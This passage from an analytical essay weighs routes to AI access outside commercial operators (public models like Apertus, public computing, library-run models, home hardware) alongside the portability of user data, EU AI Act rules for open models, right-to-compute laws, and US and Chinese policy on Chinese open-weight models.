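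Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. As operators check more people's identity documents, a future ban could exclude foreigners without affecting American customers, and fewer people in the United States would then have a reason to object.

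## Public, community and personally owned AI, and the laws that affect them

The French engineer in Ohio, barred from Fable 5 in June, could have kept using any open-weight model already saved on their own disk, because nobody can switch off such a copy remotely. But someone has to train the model first, and someone has to own a machine that can run it. Governments can pay for the model or the machines, a library or other local body can run a model for its community, and individuals can buy their own hardware.

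### Publicly funded models

The Swiss model Apertus is a good test of public AI. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the national supercomputing centre. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model with data and code that outsiders can inspect and a licence that allows commercial use.

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, handles images and audio as well as text. The model is strongest in translation, and the canton of Ticino uses it for sensitive government documents. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the largest version remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, which many builders need. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in 2025.

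Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus in a tool that answers citizens' questions. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor but still trailed commercial models in faithfulness, the degree to which the sources support every part of an answer. Liip has not yet used it for clients. Faithfulness matters most for the volunteer's water program, because an invented arsenic figure would be worse than no answer.

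A model like this is cheap by the industry's standards. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens needs 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 4.4 million hours, which at $2 an hour costs around $9 million. Staff, data work and failed experiments would add a good deal to this rough estimate, but a small country can clearly afford the total. It would be much harder to afford a frontier model, which Konwinski expects to cost billions. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus is not meant to compete with frontier models.

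Nobody can withdraw the published versions of Apertus, but later versions depend on continued funding. Some other public projects depend on private developers. Singapore's national programme, for example, built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen, as RUSI's Hurel notes, though it has also adapted Apertus.

### Public computing

Public computing lets builders choose their own model. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that gives American researchers and teachers time on public and donated machines. The EU's AI Factories offer start-ups and small firms time on European supercomputers, much of it free.

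These programmes suit a project with an end date, such as adapting a model to a local language, much better than a tool that has to answer questions every day, because an allocation runs out. They also tend to require a university affiliation, a registered company or a research proposal, so an unaffiliated builder may not qualify. For small jobs, the paperwork can be a bigger obstacle than the price of renting chips. Retraining a modest model on eight rented chips for a day takes 192 chip-hours, which costs about $384 at $2 per chip-hour.

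Public computing power is also scarce. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing for AI, and its community lead told Ibrahim that people disagree about the allocation. Companies that donate computing power can stop doing so. Stanger thinks universities rely too heavily on AI companies for computing power and research credits to write rules that bind those companies.

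### Models run by libraries

Stanger therefore proposes that civil society set up the alternative, with public libraries as natural hosts. A commercial service could also make two of the four promises in her plan, identity checks for dangerous abilities and privacy from the operator. The other two, federation and portability, would change who owns and controls the system. Federation means that many local bodies run their own AI and connect through open protocols. Portability means that users can leave and take the context they have built up with them.

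The local unit is a "Kami" (Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence), an idea from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. A Kami serves one community for stated purposes, with limits on its computing power and reach. Stanger imagines a county historical society whose Kami draws on a century of deeds, surveys and newspapers. A resident asks about her grandmother's farm and gets answers that cite the box and folder. If she finds a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive. The Kami is retired after three years unless the society's board renews it.

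EPFL reports that the Basel news outlet Bajour runs Apertus on local machines and has built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts and helps reporters compare what politicians said with what they later did. Bajour is making its tools available to other newsrooms.

Stanger's own evidence is less relevant. She says the practices behind her plan already run "at state scale in Taiwan", but her main example is a consultation in which 447 citizens discussed how platforms should deal with deepfake scams. In her American example, nearly 8,000 residents of a Kentucky county proposed and voted on ideas for its future. Both cases suggest that ordinary people can help write rules for technology, but they do not show that a library can keep a model accurate, secure and up to date.

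A Kami would also be a limited tool for builders. The resident can query the archive, but the board controls, on a small scale, whether her own program may connect to it. The three-year limit keeps the Kami accountable but inconveniences anyone who has built on it. Tiering can also be bypassed if libraries use open-weight models, because a library can ask for identification before it unlocks a dangerous ability, but anyone can download the same weights and avoid that check.

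### What a library federation would cost

Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost nearly $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and the full system $50 billion to $75 billion over five. She shares how she derived these figures only on request, so readers of the article can check little beyond the arithmetic.

The first figure comes to about $10 million per institution at both ends of the range, which seems high for what she describes. Suppose a historical society spends $10,000 on a computer and $40,000 a year on a half-time archivist. Its Kami would cost $130,000 over three years, and $10 million would pay for more than 75 of them. Shared protocols, security, legal work and model training could account for much of the difference, but the article gives no breakdown.

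The full system would cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Stanger calls this about 2% of the industry's annual spending on infrastructure, which she puts at $700 billion. Her figures give 1.4% to 2.1%, so the comparison holds at the upper end. The cost is much larger relative to library budgets. American public libraries spend very roughly $15 billion a year in total, so the plan could nearly double the cost of the library system. Spread over the country's 17,000 library outlets, that is $2.9 million to $4.4 million each over five years. Philanthropists could plausibly fund the first stage, as Stanger suggests, but the full system would need unusually generous funding from Congress.

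### A computer at home

Stanger also points to RTX Spark, a chip for personal computers that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in May. She says it lets a home computer run a model with 120 billion parameters, which she describes as "approaching frontier capability".

The first half of this claim is plausible. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits in a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. Speed depends on the model's design, because for each token the machine has to read the parameters the model uses from memory. At 300 gigabytes a second, a model that uses all its parameters for every token would write at most five tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads. Many newer models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so they run much faster.

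Mozilla found a 23-point gap for models that run on a single GPU, so "approaching frontier capability" is too generous a description. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion parameters and would need 500 gigabytes of memory even in four-bit form.

Owning the machine saves money only with steady use. A $4,000 machine that lasts four years and draws 200 watts around the clock would cost about $1,300 a year, with electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 24 cents per water report, the volunteer would spend that much on Fable 5.2 by producing roughly 5,400 reports a year, or 450 a month. Below that number, the API is cheaper and better, and a rented open model may be cheaper than either.

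Stanger warns that an AI agent running on someone's own computer may still operate under permissions that its vendor wrote and can change. Owners who want full control therefore need software they can modify as well as downloaded weights.

The table judges the four routes by the six conditions for building.

| Condition | Public model, such as Apertus | Public computing | Library-run model | Own computer |
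|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough capability | For translation, much less so for coding | As good as the open model the builder brings | Probably, for searching local records | For many small tools |
| Permission for the purpose | Broad licence | The project must fit the programme | The board decides | The owner decides, within the law and the licence |
| Will not vanish | Copies last, updates need funding | Ends with the allocation | Ends unless the board renews it | Lasts as long as the hardware, which the owner can replace |
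| Freedom to modify | Full | Full, with open weights | For the library, not each user | Full, but large models do not fit |
| Bearable price | Free weights, but running them costs money | Often free to those accepted | Free to users if the community pays | About $1,300 a year in the example |
| A way to share the result | Yes | The finished model, but usually not a lasting service | Within the community | Yes, for a small number of users |

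No route does well on every condition, but a builder can combine them. The volunteer could adapt an open model on rented or public machines, run it at home, and give the library a copy in case the home computer fails. No single operator could then withdraw the tool. The volunteer would still lack access to the newest frontier models.

### What a builder can take to another provider

People who use a closed model can protect themselves by making it easy to leave. Users of the main chat products can download their conversations, and European data protection law gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided. Stanger therefore overstates the problem in saying that the context a user builds up with one company cannot move to a rival. Stanger also compares portability to keeping a phone number after changing carrier, but context that has been moved may not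 work as it did before, because another model can behave differently when given the same text.

| What the builder has | Can it move? | What the move involves |
|---|---|---|
| Data and program code | Yes | Rewriting the parts that call one operator's API |
| Prompts and instructions | Yes, as text | Testing, since another model may interpret them differently |
| Past conversations | Usually, as a file | Paying for the new model to read them |
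| What the product has learned about the user | Partly | Copying any notes the product shows, and losing the rest |
| A fine-tuned closed model | No | Training another model on the original examples |
| Approval under a trusted access programme | No | Applying again elsewhere |

Measures meant to prevent the copying of AI models can also make it harder for users to switch providers. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic began restricting users from altering conversation history in October, to stop other developers from extracting Claude's reasoning. This might make it harder to move an unfinished conversation from another provider to Claude. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop competing models may also limit how builders can use Claude's saved answers, for instance to train a replacement.

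Switching models can take work even with open weights. DoorDash, the delivery company, told congressional investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Builders can make switching much easier by keeping test cases. For example, the volunteer could check a new model in an afternoon using fifty laboratory reports whose correct readings are known.

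### European rules on open models

The EU's AI Act relaxes some requirements for open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts a developer from both duties if it publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

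The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents, even if the weights are public. By the estimate above, Apertus falls just below that threshold, and the strongest open models probably exceed it.

These duties fall mainly on developers, so a citizen may still download a model and run it for personal purposes. Someone who modifies a model can legally become a developer, but under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines this usually happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Apertus that would be about 1.5 million chip-hours, far more than any hobbyist could obtain. How a builder uses the model can matter more, because the Act treats safety components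 in the water supply as high-risk even if the underlying model is open. A program that explains laboratory reports to residents should fall outside that category, but one that controls the chlorine dose would probably be high-risk.

Overall, the Act slightly widens what Europeans can run by making it easier to publish small and medium-sized models. It could narrow their choice of the most capable models if developers decide that releasing them in Europe is not worth the effort. Meta, which had complained about unpredictable European regulation, withheld the licence for its Llama 4 models from people living in the EU.

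### Right-to-compute laws

Montana passed the first American "right to compute" law in 2025, and lawmakers in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar protections. Montana's law requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A town's ban on running open models at home would almost certainly fail this test.

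The Montana law formally expands citizens' freedom, but it binds only state and local government, and the main threats to access in 2026 came from elsewhere. It could not have stopped the federal export order against Fable 5, and it does not require private operators to serve Montanans. Its protection would matter most if states began to restrict open models or home hardware.

### Reliance on a few Chinese developers

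Many people who chose open models to escape dependence on American operators now depend on a few Chinese companies for new versions. Bot Mutiny reports that House investigators found Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models. In the latest independent ranking the investigators reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

Companies that publish their models can close the next one or change its licence. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models, but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a reported dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about API revenue. A product director at Zhipu said openness made his company famous and helped it win trust in America, where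 people would not accept a Chinese API. Zhipu may have less reason to publish its models once it has won those customers.

Licences for open models are already tightening, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that some new ones require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These terms don't cover volunteers directly, but a volunteer may rent an open model from a large cloud company that passes on the licence fee. The committee also says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, so today's prices may not last.

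### The House chairmen's report

The committee's report, published on 20 November with the House's China committee, compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The Republican chairmen of the two committees argue that models would be harder to remove, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. For example, the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its main model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

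The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and bans on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

Private citizens could still run Qwen at home under these restrictions, but builders could do less for public bodies. A researcher on a federal contract would have to switch models or seek a waiver, and a water utility might refuse the volunteer's program to avoid an argument about whether it performs a sensitive function. The proposed American initiative would widen choice if its models were good enough. Much of the disruption would come from timing, because a ban that took effect before a good American replacement existed would leave these builders with weaker models or more expensive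 closed ones.

Congress has not adopted these proposals. Cheung and Wang say that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule announced in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government rescinded the rule before it took effect. Zhou also mentions no general ban on Chinese open models as of mid-October 2026.

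### China's proposed export controls

China's own export controls could also reduce the supply of Chinese models. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted technology exports. Technology that is already open source would be exempt. The public could comment until 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

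The details favour giving foreigners access to a model over giving them a copy. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson as saying that foreigners' use of a restricted model through an API, website or app would not count as an export of technology, and nor would lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count. Companies that want to publish restricted technology as open source would get a nearly automatic licence.

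Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with Chinese state television, gives some of the thresholds in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. It mentions models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, models with more than two trillion parameters, and models among the ten most capable in the world. Whatever a model's size, China would ban its export if it was trained on what China classes as core national data, and restrict its export if it was trained on "important" data. The account adds that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered, then released models openly and licensed them abroad.

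For now, the proposal takes almost nothing away from citizens outside China. It matters because it would let Beijing slow or refuse the release of the strongest future models. Officials have already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to Cheung and Wang, and a Chinese law professor has proposed that core technology bearing on national security should in principle stay closed. Security workers have particular reason to watch the final list, because the draft restricts AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. That ability is part of what makes models like GLM-5.3 useful to defenders whose requests closed models refuse.

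A builder who relies on a Chinese model can save the weights now as a precaution. Even a trillion-parameter model in four-bit form fits on an ordinary one-terabyte disk, and the builder can rent a machine to run it when needed.
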